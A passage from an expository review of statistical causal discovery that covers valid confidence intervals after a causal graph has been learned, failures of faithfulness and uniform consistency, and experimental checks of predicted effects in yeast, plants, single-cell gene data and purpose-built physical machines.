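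Gradu and colleagues address the other half of the problem, the bias from using the same data twice. The simplest remedy is to learn the graph from one part of the data and compute the interval from the rest, but this leaves fewer cases for each step. Their method instead uses all the data for both steps and adds random noise to each graph's score before picking the best one. The noise limits how much the chosen graph can depend on the particular sample. The idea comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing anyone's record.

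The analyst then computes an ordinary interval at a stricter error level. To keep the overall error at α with n cases, the level is

(α − γ) · exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/γ)/2)),

where γ is a small number that the analyst chooses, and a smaller ε means more noise. In their simulations with 500 cases, ε ranged from 0.025 to 0.15. At the noisy end, the formula requires an interval about a quarter longer than the ordinary one. At the other end, the search is more accurate but the interval has to be about two and a half times as long. For intervals of equal length, the noisy search found the right graph more often than data splitting in almost all of their comparisons.

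This guarantee, like that of data splitting, covers only the effect as the chosen graph defines it. If the search in the two-variable example picks Y → X, the effect of X on Y under that graph is 0, so a report of 0 counts as correct even though the true effect is 0.3. Gradu and colleagues defend this by arguing that every graph, including one drawn by an expert, is only an approximation. That is a fair argument when the goal is to describe data, but an official deciding whether to change X needs to know the effect in the actual system.

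### Repeating the search many times

Chang and colleagues aim at the true effect. They assume the Markov condition, faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and they require the analyst to know that the outcome comes after the treatment. Their procedure builds on PC:

1. Run PC many times. Each time, replace every test statistic with a random draw from a bell curve centred on its observed value.
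2. Discard any result that no causal graph could produce, for example one with a cycle.
3. For each remaining CPDAG, list the possible effects as IDA does, and compute an interval for each.
4. Report all the intervals together.

The observed statistics contain sampling error, and a single wrong test can make the learned graph wrong. But with enough random runs, at least one will probably have all its statistics close to their error-free values. That run finds the right class of graphs, so its intervals include one for the true graph. The procedure also keeps links more readily as the number of runs grows, so that weak links don't disappear in that run.

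With 500 cases and a suitable setting for that threshold, the intervals had nearly the same coverage as if the graph had been known. Only about 7 percent of the runs gave a usable graph. More runs improved coverage but made the intervals longer, and Chang and colleagues have no general formula for how much longer. They suggest choosing the threshold that leaves the fewest usable graphs, a rule of thumb that worked in their simulations.

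The method gave a 95 percent interval of 0.84 to 0.94 for the effect of Erk on Akt, two proteins in immune cells. Experiments had already confirmed that Erk acts on Akt. This agreement is weaker support for the method than it appears, because the analysis ruled out in advance that Akt acts on Erk and also used biological knowledge about the order of the other proteins.

Kang, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery*, found that in small samples the collection of graphs from such repeated runs contains the true CPDAG less often than it should. The easier threshold also lets in many links that exist only because of the added noise. Their own threshold, which rises slowly with the number of runs, produced much tighter collections with similar coverage. That should also shorten the intervals for effects, although the paper's guarantee is only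 for the graph.

### Which weak links make intervals long

Doubt about a link does not always matter much. In the blood pressure example, suppose it is unclear whether poor sleep also has a small direct effect on blood pressure. An analyst who wrongly leaves this link out may get the effect of anxiety on stroke slightly wrong, but the error is proportional to the strength of the link. If the link is too weak to detect, the error is about as small as the sampling error.

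The link from weight to blood pressure is different because it creates the collider that shows anxiety influences blood pressure and not the reverse. If that link is too weak to detect, the effect of anxiety on stroke could be 0.2 or 0, and this gap does not shrink as the link gets weaker. Zhao calls this kind of weak link "malignant" and the earlier kind "benign", and gives a test on the graph that separates them. In 8,186 of 8,426 cases with five variables, allowing for a benign link does not widen the interval in large samples. A malignant link keeps any single interval from shrinking as the sample grows. Researchers can use the test to find which link is worth measuring better, though Zhao's results allow for only one or two weak links at a time.

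### What the guarantees depend on

| Method | Assumptions behind the guarantee | Effect it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Strieder and Drton | Linear equations, Gaussian noise with equal variances, no hidden common causes | The true one |
| Wang and colleagues | Linear equations, independent noise (non-Gaussian if the answer is to be informative), no hidden common causes | The true one |
| Gradu and colleagues | Independent cases; the graph may be wrong | The one the chosen graph defines |
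| Chang and colleagues | Markov condition, faithfulness, no hidden common causes, outcome after treatment | The true one |

These guarantees hold only when their assumptions do. In the earlier example of a fork that looks like an equal-variance chain, the true effect of X on Y is 0. With 100 typical cases, the large-sample version of Strieder and Drton's method gives an interval of about 0.24 to 0.96, which narrows around 0.6 as more data are added. The method does not detect the problem because it compares each model only with the best one in its own class, so it always accepts some value for the effect.

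If no order fits the data, the set of orders is empty, which is a warning that the model's assumptions may be wrong. Wang and colleagues chose their test partly because it can give this warning. But the set can be non-empty even when there is a hidden cause, as in the earlier example where the hidden cause and the noise of X were Gaussian.

Chang and colleagues discuss replacing PC with FCI, which allows for hidden causes. They would then have to decide what to report when some graph in the collection does not identify the effect. One option they mention is to return the interval from minus infinity to infinity, which is always correct but uninformative. Another is to compute bounds on the effect under each such graph and build confidence sets for those bounds, which they leave for future work.

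## Do effects nearly cancel, and what does that do to finite samples?

Every method that infers causes from independences relies on faithfulness or something close to it. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. In a linear model, two effects cancel only if the coefficients satisfy an equation such as b = −ac. The solutions form a surface with no volume in the space of possible coefficients.

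That argument is mathematically correct, but no sample can show that a correlation is exactly zero. At best it can show that the correlation is too small to distinguish from zero, and the coefficients that make it so small fill a layer around the surface that, unlike the surface, has volume. How much this matters is one of the two main points on which supporters and critics of causal discovery disagree.

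### A strong effect that leaves almost no correlation

Robins and colleagues use smoking as their example. X is the number of cigarettes someone smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z stands for all their common causes, which nobody measured. Each variable has variance 1:

X = aZ + noise
Y = bX + cZ + noise

The correlation of X and Y is b + ac. If a = 0.9, b = 0.72 and c = −0.8, the correlation is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0. Suppose X is smoking and Y is harm to health. Smoking does a lot of harm, but heavy smokers also tend to have some trait that protects them by the same amount. An analyst who assumes faithfulness would wrongly infer from the zero correlation that smoking is harmless.

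If c is −0.79 instead, the effects don't cancel exactly, so faithfulness holds, but the correlation is only 0.009. With n cases, the estimate of such a small correlation has a standard error of about 1/√n, and a test at the 5 percent level detects the correlation only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A 50 percent chance of detecting it requires n to be about (1.96 / 0.009)², or 47,000.

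| c | Correlation of X and Y | Cases needed for even odds of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | no number is enough |
| −0.799 | 0.0009 | 4.7 million |
| −0.79 | 0.009 | 47,000 |
| −0.75 | 0.045 | 1,900 |
| −0.7 | 0.09 | 470 |
| −0.5 | 0.27 | about 50 |

The effect of smoking is 0.72 in every row. Given a and b, c can be anywhere from about −1.60 to 0.30. With 1,000 cases, the test will probably miss the correlation if c is between −0.87 and −0.73, which is about 7 percent of that range. With 100,000 cases, that share falls to 0.7 percent. Larger samples shrink it further but never to zero.

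### Why no sample size is enough for every model

A test is *pointwise consistent* if, for each model that the assumptions allow, the chance of a wrong conclusion goes to zero as the sample grows, though the sample size needed may differ between models. A test is *uniformly consistent* if a single sample size makes that chance small for every allowed model, except those whose effect is too close to the hypothesised value to matter. Analysts don't know which model is true, so they can't tell from pointwise consistency whether their sample is large enough.

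Robins and colleagues proved that, if there may be hidden common causes, the Markov condition and faithfulness allow pointwise consistent tests of causal effects but not uniformly consistent ones, apart from tests that always return "no conclusion". The same holds for estimates, and there are no valid confidence intervals that shrink to the true effect.

The proof finds, for each sample size, two models that the sample cannot separate. Let Q be a model in which smoking has no effect and X and Y are independent. Suppose a test returns "no effect" under Q with probability 0.95 when it has 47,000 cases. Now let P be the smoking model with c so close to −0.8 that 47,000 cases from P look like 47,000 cases from Q. The test must then return "no effect" under P with probability close to 0.95, although the effect is 0.72. A larger sample would separate these two models, but it would not separate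 Q from a model with c even closer to −0.8. An interval that shrinks to zero under Q has the same problem, because at that sample size it also excludes 0.72 under P.

Measuring more variables does not remove the difficulty. Robins and colleagues show that in linear Gaussian models, no set of measured variables gives a uniformly consistent test of the effect if hidden causes remain possible. If the time order is unknown, uniform consistency can fail even without hidden causes, because the links that reveal an arrow's direction may be arbitrarily weak. This is why the honest intervals in the last section stay wide when such a link is hard to detect. Randomising X solves the problem because it removes the arrow from Z to X, so the remaining correlation is due to the effect alone.

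Bayesians can object that a worst case is a poor guide if it is improbable, and Robins and colleagues partly agree. If the prior gives every graph a fixed probability and spreads the coefficients smoothly, models whose effects nearly cancel lose weight as the sample grows, and the posterior probability of "no effect" approaches 1 when X and Y are independent. But at any given sample size, the posterior also depends on the prior probability that there are no hidden common causes. Suppose the sample correlation is 0 in 1,000 cases, and the analyst compares "no effect and no hidden cause" with "an effect and a hidden cause", under which every correlation from −1 to 1 was equally likely. The data are about 25 times as probable under the first explanation. An analyst who thought the two equally likely beforehand is now fairly sure that X has no effect on Y. An epidemiologist who gave the absence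 of hidden causes a prior probability of 1 in 100 now gives it only about 1 in 5.

### Humphreys and Freedman against the algorithms

The philosopher Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman had attacked the algorithms years before this theorem appeared, in a 1996 review of *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (reprinted as *The Grand Leap* in 2009). They granted that the algorithms were computationally impressive and that the mathematics might be of some interest. But they argued that the theory solves a problem far removed from inferring causes from imperfect data, that its advocates had "no real success stories to report", and that it settled nothing about what causation means.

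Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1997) responded in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search*. Their general position is that the theory derives the consequences of explicit assumptions. Their book describes faithfulness as the assumption that independences come from causal structure rather than from coincidental parameter values. Scheines wrote a plainer account, *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, after many people at a conference at Notre Dame found the theory hard to understand or assess. He notes that Glymour had explained the theory's assumptions there, and when they might fail.

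In *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?*, Freedman and Humphreys (1999) remained critical. They called claims of a rigorous method "premature at best" and said that "the theorems have no implications for samples of any realistic size". They also thought the examples meant to illustrate the algorithms were evidence of failure.

The theorem largely supports Freedman and Humphreys on sample size, and two of its four authors, Scheines and Spirtes, are among the people they were criticising. No finite sample comes with the guarantee that the earlier theorems give for infinite ones. But Freedman and Humphreys went further than the theorem does. A procedure without a worst-case guarantee may still be right most of the time, and how often it is right is an empirical question. The theorem also applies to methods that the critics' colleagues used every day. Robins and colleagues point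 out that stepwise regression, and any other technique that drops variables with small estimated effects, lacks uniform consistency too.

Carnegie Mellon philosophers have since studied what remains possible without such a guarantee. According to the university's account of this work, an inferred arrow can flip direction repeatedly as data accumulate. The department defends searches based on independence tests on the grounds that their conclusions reverse no more often than necessary.

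### Assuming that nothing nearly cancels

One response to the theorem is to strengthen the faithfulness assumption. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) defines *λ-strong-faithfulness* for Gaussian data. It requires that whenever the graph does not make two variables independent given some set of others, their correlation given that set is larger than λ in absolute value. With λ = 0 this is ordinary faithfulness. With any positive λ and no hidden common causes, the unmodified PC algorithm and similar searches are uniformly consistent.

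The required sample size depends on λ. If λ is 0.01, an analyst can treat estimated correlations below 0.005 as zero and needs about 150,000 cases to keep the error rate of each test below 5 percent. PC runs many tests, so it would need more cases.

Zhang and Spirtes also propose a milder condition, the *k-constraint*. It allows arrows of any strength, but requires the correlation between two linked variables, whatever other variables are held fixed, to be at least k times the coefficient of the arrow between them, so a small correlation means a small direct effect. In the smoking example with c = −0.79, the ratio is 0.009 / 0.72 = 0.0125, so the constraint rules the model out if k is 0.02. Because arrows can still be weak, the search must return "no conclusion" when the links it needs to find directions fall below some threshold.

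Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, weaken the condition further. They impose it only on *triangles*, sets of three variables that are all linked to one another, and only on some of the conditioning sets. Cancellation elsewhere in a graph leaves evidence in the data, so there is less need to rule it out in advance. An invented example shows how. Let A, B, C and D have variance 1, with

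B = 0.25A + noise
C = 0.5B + noise
D = 0.4A + 0.8C + noise

The true graph is A → B → C → D with an extra arrow A → D. The correlation between A and B is 0.25, and D's correlation with each of A and B is 0.5. Since 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5, A and B are independent given D, even though A influences B. PC therefore removes the link between A and B and returns A → D ← C — B. That graph implies that A and B are uncorrelated, so an analyst who checks it against the data will see that something is wrong.

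Spirtes and Zhang build this check into their procedure. The procedure also tests more conditioning sets than PC does before directing an edge, and marks a triple as ambiguous if the results conflict. If the final graph fails the check, the procedure returns "Unknown" for every effect, as it would here. If the graph passes, the procedure estimates effects by regression wherever all the edges at a variable are directed.

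They prove that this estimator is uniformly consistent when there are no hidden common causes and the number of variables stays fixed as the sample grows. It requires more computation, and its tests hold more variables fixed, which makes them less likely to detect weak associations. They say it is unclear whether their assumption is substantially more likely to hold than the strong one, or whether the procedure is more accurate in practice. The smoking example gives some reason for doubt, because Z, X and Y form a triangle, so the weaker assumption still has to rule out that case.

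### Choosing the graph with the fewest arrows

Raskutti and Uhler (2013) propose a different algorithm in *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations*. It goes through every possible causal order of the variables. For each order, it draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two remain dependent when all the other variables before the later one are held fixed. It then picks the order that needs the fewest arrows.

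In the example with A, B, C and D, all 24 orders need at least four arrows, and every graph with four is in the same equivalence class as the true one. The method therefore returns undirected edges between A and B and between B and C, with arrows from A and C into D. The possible effects of A on B are 0.25 and 0, whereas PC would have given only 0. Raskutti and Uhler prove that their method finds the right class under strictly weaker conditions than faithfulness.

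This method also fails when effects cancel inside a triangle. In the earlier graph with X → Y, X → M and Y → M, the effects cancel so that the data fit the chain X → M → Y. The algorithm wrongly picks the chain because it has two arrows and the true graph has three. With a finite sample, the algorithm must also test which dependences are real, and it can miss weak ones, as PC does.

Faithfulness can also fail without opposing effects. If X records whether two fair coins match, X is independent of each coin alone, so PC finds no links. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) develops an assumption for such cases and conjectures that the fewest-arrows rule can still find the collider in some of them.

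### How much of the parameter space is close to cancelling

Whether strong faithfulness is a reasonable assumption depends partly on what share of models satisfy it. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) calculated this share in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* for linear Gaussian models with noise variance 1 and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With three variables that are all linked, an association can vanish in six ways. Each corresponds to a surface in the space of coefficients, and models close to a surface violate strong faithfulness. With more variables and links, the number of surfaces grows quickly and they become more curved, so a larger share of models violates the assumption.

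For a *tree*, where exactly one route connects any two variables, they proved that the share of models that violate λ-strong-faithfulness is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1) with p variables. They have similar formulas for graphs whose links form a single ring, and for graphs in which one variable influences another through p − 2 separate intermediates. They also simulated 10,000 random graphs for each setting. For ten variables:

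| Graph | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree (lower bound) | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Single ring (lower bound) | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Eight separate intermediates (lower bound) | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Random graph, two neighbours per variable on average (simulated) | nearly 1 | about 0.9 | about 0.7 |
| Cases for even odds of detecting a correlation of size λ | about 400 | about 38,000 | about 3.8 million |

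So in a sparse random system of ten variables, even 38,000 cases would usually leave at least one real association that a test is as likely to miss as to find. Large coefficients do not always help. When Uhler and colleagues excluded coefficients close to zero, the share of violations fell a lot for trees and somewhat less for rings, but hardly changed for graphs with many intermediate variables, because strong effects can cancel as easily as weak ones.

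These figures are an upper estimate of the trouble in practice. A model counts as a violation if a single association is too weak, and with ten variables there can be more than 11,000 combinations of a pair and a conditioning set. PC tests only some of these, although counting only the kind it needs lowered the share just slightly in the simulations. A missed association may also remove only one link, far from the effect that the analyst cares about. The share also depends on the choice of a uniform distribution. Uhler and colleagues note that more weight near zero would raise it and more weight near −1 and 1 would lower it. *Faithfulness and learning hypergraphs from discrete distributions* (2014) does similar calculations for discrete data and finds exact shares for some models.

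The results are worse with many variables. Even for trees with few links per variable, the number of variables has to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of cases for violations to become rare. Uhler and colleagues conclude that consistency for PC with more variables than cases "seems rather unrealistic" unless real coefficients are distributed very differently. The vitamin B2 study that introduced IDA had far more genes than samples. Its ranking could still be useful, but no theorem about recovering the right equivalence class makes that likely.

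### When the independence test itself has no guarantee

So far the examples have been linear and Gaussian, where testing for conditional independence amounts to testing whether a correlation is zero. Without such restrictions, the tests lose their guarantees. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) consider tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. They prove that if a test wrongly rejects independence at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the distribution, then it also detects any given dependence at most 5 percent of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in 20.

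Roughly, the reason is that a continuous variable can hide any amount of information in its later decimal places. Suppose X and Y are associated in a way that Z does not explain. In a second case, the digits of Z after the tenth decimal place encode the value of X, so Z determines X, and X and Y are independent given Z. Someone who does not know the code sees the same kind of data in both cases, so a test that correctly rejects conditional independence in the first case must also wrongly reject it in the second.

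This problem does not arise in tests of ordinary independence, with nothing held fixed, because the analyst can shuffle the values of Y at random to see how strong an association chance alone would produce. It also disappears if Z has only a few values, because the analyst can then test within each group of observations that share a value of Z.

For continuous Z, the analyst has to assume something about the distribution. Shah and Peters propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, and testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. With 10,000 cases and equally good regressions, each mean squared error should therefore be well below 0.01. The test misses dependences that leave the prediction errors uncorrelated, such as Y = X² + noise when X is symmetric around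 zero and unrelated to Z.

Conventional studies share this weakness. Robins and colleagues point out that even when researchers know the time order and have measured every common cause, no uniformly consistent test of the effect exists if those causes are continuous or have very many values, unless researchers assume that the causes' influence is smooth. Epidemiologists routinely make that assumption when they adjust for age and blood pressure. It seems easier to defend than strong faithfulness, because it concerns the shape of a few relationships and does not require every association in the system to exceed a threshold.

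### Systems that cancel effects by design

The measure-zero argument treats coefficients as if they were drawn at random. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) objects that control systems, which are common in the life and social sciences, exist to hold some variable constant by cancelling the effects of disturbances.

A thermostat is a simple case. Let D be the number of degrees by which the weather would move a room away from its target temperature, and H the number of degrees that the heating and cooling system adds or removes. The deviation from the target is

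I = D + H,

and the thermostat sets H = −G·I, where the gain G measures how strongly it reacts. Solving the two equations gives I = D / (1 + G). Suppose the standard deviation of D is 5 degrees, G is 100, and a researcher records the room temperature with a separate thermometer whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The recorded temperature then has a correlation of about 0.10 with the weather and −0.10 with the heating. Yet forcing the heating up by 5 degrees' worth would warm the room by 5 degrees. The weather and the heating have a correlation of −1, although they are connected only through the room temperature.

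Raising the gain G from 100 to 400 lowers the correlation between weather and room temperature to about 0.02, which 1,000 readings would usually be too few to detect. Any high gain does this, so the effects nearly cancel over a large set of parameter values, without any precise coincidence. Kennaway concludes that no method that requires faithfulness applies to such systems.

The body regulates itself in a similar way. Exercise produces heat but sweating removes it, so core temperature changes little, and exercise and temperature might look unrelated in a survey. Cells also regulate the activity of many genes, which raises the same concern for the gene studies where researchers have most often used causal discovery.

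Faithfulness is easier to defend when nothing in the system is holding an outcome at a target. In the dispute over payments to released prisoners, Glymour found it implausible that the money's benefit had exactly offset the harm from unemployment. No mechanism was adjusting the payments to keep crime constant, the way a thermostat adjusts heating to keep temperature constant.

Defenders can also reply that a thermostat is a feedback loop, so it breaks the assumption that the graph has no cycles as well as faithfulness. Measurements taken every few seconds might show the room cooling before the heating responds, and a graph with separate variables for each moment would have no cycle. But the better the control, the smaller that change is, and the more precise the measurements have to be. An experimenter can avoid this problem by switching off the thermostat and setting the heating by hand.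 The room temperature then changes with both the heating and the weather.

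## Do predicted effects match experiments?

Experiments can also test methods that estimate effects without a known causal graph. Researchers predict effects from passive observations, carry out the interventions and compare the results with the predictions. Theory can't replace these tests, because nobody knows in advance how often real systems satisfy the methods' assumptions. But few systems can be tested this way, because somebody must have recorded the system undisturbed and also intervened on it many times under the same conditions. Most examples come from genetics, where laboratories can disable genes one at a time.

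### Deleting genes in yeast

*Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues, 2010) reports the first experimental test of IDA, a method that lists the possible effects under every graph in an equivalence class. The data came from an earlier project that had measured gene activity in 63 ordinary yeast cultures and in strains that each lacked one gene. After cleaning, the data covered 5,361 genes and 234 of these strains.

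The researchers used IDA to predict, from the ordinary cultures' data alone, how strongly each of the 234 genes influences each of the other 5,360. They ranked these predictions, about 1.25 million in all, by size. Then they calculated the same effects from the deletion strains and counted a prediction as a hit if the measured effect was among the largest tenth. For comparison, they ran Lasso and Elastic-net, two regression methods for data with more variables than cases. They repeated the test on simulated gene networks from a public competition. The table gives the simulated setting where IDA's advantage was largest.

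| Method | Hits among the 50 largest predicted effects in yeast | Hits among 10 predictions in each of five simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | 33 | 4, 4, 5, 1, 2 |
| Lasso | 10 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| Elastic-net | 8 | 3, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Random guessing | about 5 | about 1 in each |

The yeast result is striking because there were 85 times as many genes as cultures. By Uhler and colleagues' calculations, PC is very unlikely to have found the right equivalence class from so few cultures. Apparently a ranking of predicted effects can be useful even when the graph used to produce it is mostly wrong.

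The test doesn't measure how accurately a method predicts the size of effects, though. The largest tenth contains about 125,000 effects, so a hit means only that the measured effect was larger than nine out of ten others. A method whose predictions were all ten times too large would get the same score. IDA's lower bounds also have no sign, so the ranking doesn't predict whether a deletion will raise or lower another gene's activity. And a deletion takes a gene's activity to zero, probably far outside the range seen in the ordinary cultures, so even a slope that is correct within that range might predict the wrong change.

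The comparison with chance is also a little generous to the method. The standard deviation of 2.1 hits for random guessing is the value for 50 independent guesses, but a single deletion that disrupts much of the cell could produce several hits at once.

Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues expected the result to carry over to other problems because mathematical theory supports IDA. That argument is weak because the theory assumes no hidden common causes and no feedback, and nobody has shown that yeast satisfies either condition. Evidence that IDA works on other problems has to come from other experiments.

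### Predicting which genes change flowering time

Stekhoven, Moraes and colleagues (2012), in *Causal stability ranking*, did new experiments on genes that IDA had helped to choose. They started from 47 measurements of the activity of 21,326 genes in natural varieties of thale cress, a small plant that biologists often study, and the time each variety takes to flower. They ran IDA on 100 random halves of the data and ranked the genes by how consistently they came near the top of IDA's results.

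Biologists already knew that five of the top 25 genes affect flowering. Three of those five are on a curated list of 119 flowering genes, and 25 genes picked at random would include an average of 0.14 genes from that list.

The experiments concerned the other 20 genes. Seeds of plants lacking the gene were readily available for 13 of them, and enough plants grew to test nine. Stekhoven and colleagues measured flowering in up to three ways: days to flowering with short days, days to flowering with long days, and the number of leaves before flowering. For four of the nine genes, plants lacking the gene differed significantly from normal plants at the 5 percent level on at least one measure.

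The p-values are not corrected for the 21 tests. If none of the nine genes mattered, about one would still pass at least one test by chance. Four passed, which is clearly more, but the smallest p-value was 0.02, so no single gene would remain significant after a correction. The ranking probably found genes that matter, but one can't say with confidence which of the four they are.

A comparison with randomly chosen genes would have helped more, because it's hard to know how often disabling an arbitrary gene detectably changes flowering time. If a third of genes have that effect, four out of nine is unremarkable. However, Stekhoven and colleagues point out that disabling one gene may hide a real influence, because many of the plant's genes have a near-duplicate that can take over.

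The method also gives an upper bound on the rate of false selections, but the bound is too loose to help here. For the top gene it is 0.0032 per gene tested, which allows up to 68 false selections across the 21,326 genes, more than the 25 genes on the whole list.

Stekhoven and colleagues also compared their ranking with those from plain IDA, Lasso, Elastic-net and simple correlations on the yeast data, and theirs did best. They used the same 63 cultures and 234 deletions as the 2010 study, so this result is not independent support for IDA.

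### A stricter test with more deletions

By 2016 there was a larger yeast data set, with 160 ordinary cultures, 1,479 deletion strains and 6,170 genes. Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, including Peter Bühlmann, who had also worked on the 2010 test, used it to compare several methods in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (2016). They warned that the 2010 result depends rather sensitively on how one defines a hit. The 2010 team had varied the cutoff from the largest 1 percent of effects to the largest 50 percent without changing the outcome of the comparison, so the sensitivity presumably comes from other choices, such as how to calculate an effect from noisy measurements.

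Their new definition is much stricter. Deleting one gene has a *strong intervention effect* on another if each gene's activity falls outside its range in all the other data. Only 10,757 of about nine million pairs meet this standard, or roughly one in 850.

The researchers split the deletion strains into five blocks. To predict the effects of the deletions in each block, they trained each method on the ordinary cultures and the other four blocks. The method they were promoting, *invariant causal prediction*, looks for relationships that stay the same across experimental conditions. Its four most confident predictions were all strong effects, as were seven of its top 20. Random guessing would find at most 0.03 strong effects in 20 predictions, on average.

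This is better evidence of accurate prediction than the 2010 test, but it doesn't show that observational data are enough. Invariant causal prediction finds no causes when it has data from only one condition. Meinshausen and colleagues also ran PC, GES and regression, both on the ordinary cultures alone and on the observational and interventional data together. The results were only slightly better with both kinds of data.

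There is also some doubt about what the seven hits mean. A yeast gene's systematic name records its position on the chromosome, and at least four of the hits are pairs of close neighbours, such as YMR104C and YMR103C. Deleting a stretch of DNA can disturb the gene next to it, whatever the deleted gene does. If that happened here, the deletion changed two equations of the causal model instead of one, and the hit is weak evidence of how the first gene's activity influences the second. A database of known gene interactions supports only one of the seven.

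### Thousands of genes in single cells

Biologists can now switch off hundreds of genes in one experiment and measure gene activity in each cell, which gives them data on both undisturbed cells and many interventions. These data can be used to check how often an association in undisturbed cells corresponds to an effect. *VI-VS* started with ten genes, looked for others associated with them in undisturbed cells, and checked which of these changed when the original gene was switched off. Of the associations found by ordinary regression, 95 percent had no matching change. The paper's own method reduced this to 70 percent. Some of the mismatches may be real effects in the opposite direction, where the associated gene affects the original one.

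Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022), in *CausalBench*, built a public benchmark from two experiments of this kind. One used a human leukaemia cell line called K562, with 622 genes switched off in turn, and the other a line of cells from the retina called RPE1, with 383. Each experiment has more than 160,000 cells, of which about 11,000 are undisturbed. Nobody knows the true graph, so the researchers scored predictions against a fifth of the data that they had held back:

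- For each predicted arrow from A to B, they measured how far switching off A shifts the distribution of B. They used the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the average amount by which one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other. A higher average over all the arrows is better.
- They sampled pairs with no predicted path from A to B, and calculated the share for which switching off A did change B. This is the *false omission rate*, and lower is better.

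They combined the two scores into a ranking of 12 methods. Here are six of them:

| Method | Data used | Rank on K562 | Rank on RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRNBoost, which predicts each gene from the others with decision trees | Undisturbed cells | 1 | 2 |
| Sortnregress, which orders genes by variance and regresses each on the earlier ones | Undisturbed cells | 3 | 1 |
| DCDI-G, which fits a causal model with neural networks | Both kinds | 2 | 3 |
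| GES | Undisturbed cells | 5 | 11 |
| GIES, an extension of GES for experimental data | Both kinds | 7 | 12 |
| PC | Undisturbed cells | 8 | 5 |

Two simple methods that don't try to work out which causal graphs fit the data ranked in the top three on both cell lines. GIES did worse than GES, although it had far more informative data. For most methods that used only undisturbed cells, the number of cells made little difference, so sampling error is probably not their main problem.

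The test put the causal methods at a disadvantage, though. PC, GES and GIES could not handle all the genes at once, so the researchers ran them on separate groups of genes. Any gene outside a group could then be a hidden common cause of genes within it, and these methods assume there are none. Genes also regulate each other in loops, which a graph without cycles cannot represent. GRNBoost did well mainly because it predicted so many arrows that it missed few effects, but many of those arrows were wrong.

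Later progress on this benchmark has relied on more experimental information. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model trained to predict the results of experiments that nobody had done. When those predictions were added to the real data, the best methods from a public CausalBench competition had a lower false omission rate. This is useful to a laboratory, but it doesn't show what can be learned from undisturbed cells alone.

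### How variances give away the order in simulated data

Alexander Reisach, Christof Seiler and Sebastian Weichwald introduced sortnregress in 2021 to show that many simulated benchmarks accidentally contain a clue to the causal order, not as a serious competitor to other methods. In most simulations, as in systems with equal noise variances, variables further down the causal order vary more. Ni cites Reisach and colleagues' finding that such patterns can make common simulated problems unusually easy for some methods.

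A popular simulation design uses noise of variance 1 and coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. In a chain of variables, each step multiplies the variance by 1.75 on average and adds 1, so the expected variance grows from 1 for the first variable to about 358 for the tenth. Sorting the variables by variance therefore recovers most of the causal order without causal reasoning.

Some well-known methods exploit this clue unintentionally. NOTEARS, for example, searches for the graph that leaves the smallest total squared error, with a penalty for extra arrows. In the running example, the total noise variance under each of the three equivalent graphs is:

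| Graph | Original data | After dividing each variable by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | 3.00 | 2.14 |
| X ← M → Y | 3.20 | 2.14 |
| X ← M ← Y | 3.42 | 2.14 |

On the original scale, least squares picks the true graph. After standardising, the three graphs tie, so least squares can't distinguish them. Reisach et al. found that such methods score worse on standardised data. A method that seemed to have learned causal directions may have learned only which variables vary most.

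Standardising the variables leaves some clues to their causal order. If each coefficient in the chain has a square of 1.75, noise makes up 36 percent of the second variable's variance but only about 0.3 percent of the tenth's. Standardising doesn't change these shares, so a method could still recover the order from how predictable each variable is. Few real systems are likely to have variables that become almost perfectly predictable after ten steps.

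Chevalley and colleagues conclude from Sortnregress's high rank that real gene data also contain a usable variance pattern. They may be right, but their scoring could also have raised its rank. They score with the Wasserstein distance, which is measured in units of gene activity, so the same relative change gives a larger distance in a gene whose activity varies a lot. Sortnregress always draws its arrows towards genes with higher variance, which would raise its score even if variance carried no information about causes.

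### Machines with known causes

Simulated data may be unrealistic, and the true graph is unknown for data from real cells. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two machines built to avoid both problems. One is a wind tunnel with fans, a hatch and pressure sensors. The other is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and light sensors. A computer sets the controls and records the measurements. The researchers worked out the graph from physics and randomised experiments, but they note that weak effects may be missing from it and that outside air pressure is a hidden common cause of all the pressure readings.

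On observational data from the light tunnel, GES found the strong, nearly linear effects of the light source on the sensors. It did poorly on the effects of the filters, where the light dims and brightens again as one filter turns, and on those of some small extra lamps, which show only when the main light is dim or the filters block it. In the wind tunnel, PCMCI+, a method for time series, did about as well as random guessing, even though the data matched the conditions it was designed for.

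Another of their experiments shows how much it helps to know the graph. They used regression to predict a light sensor's reading, then checked the predictions while manipulating the machine. The regression on only the sensor's direct causes, the three colour settings of the lamp, was the most stable. Regressions that included many more variables predicted best under the original conditions, but got worse when the researchers intervened on those extra variables. Observational data did predict what happened under intervention here, but only because the researchers already knew which variables were the causes.

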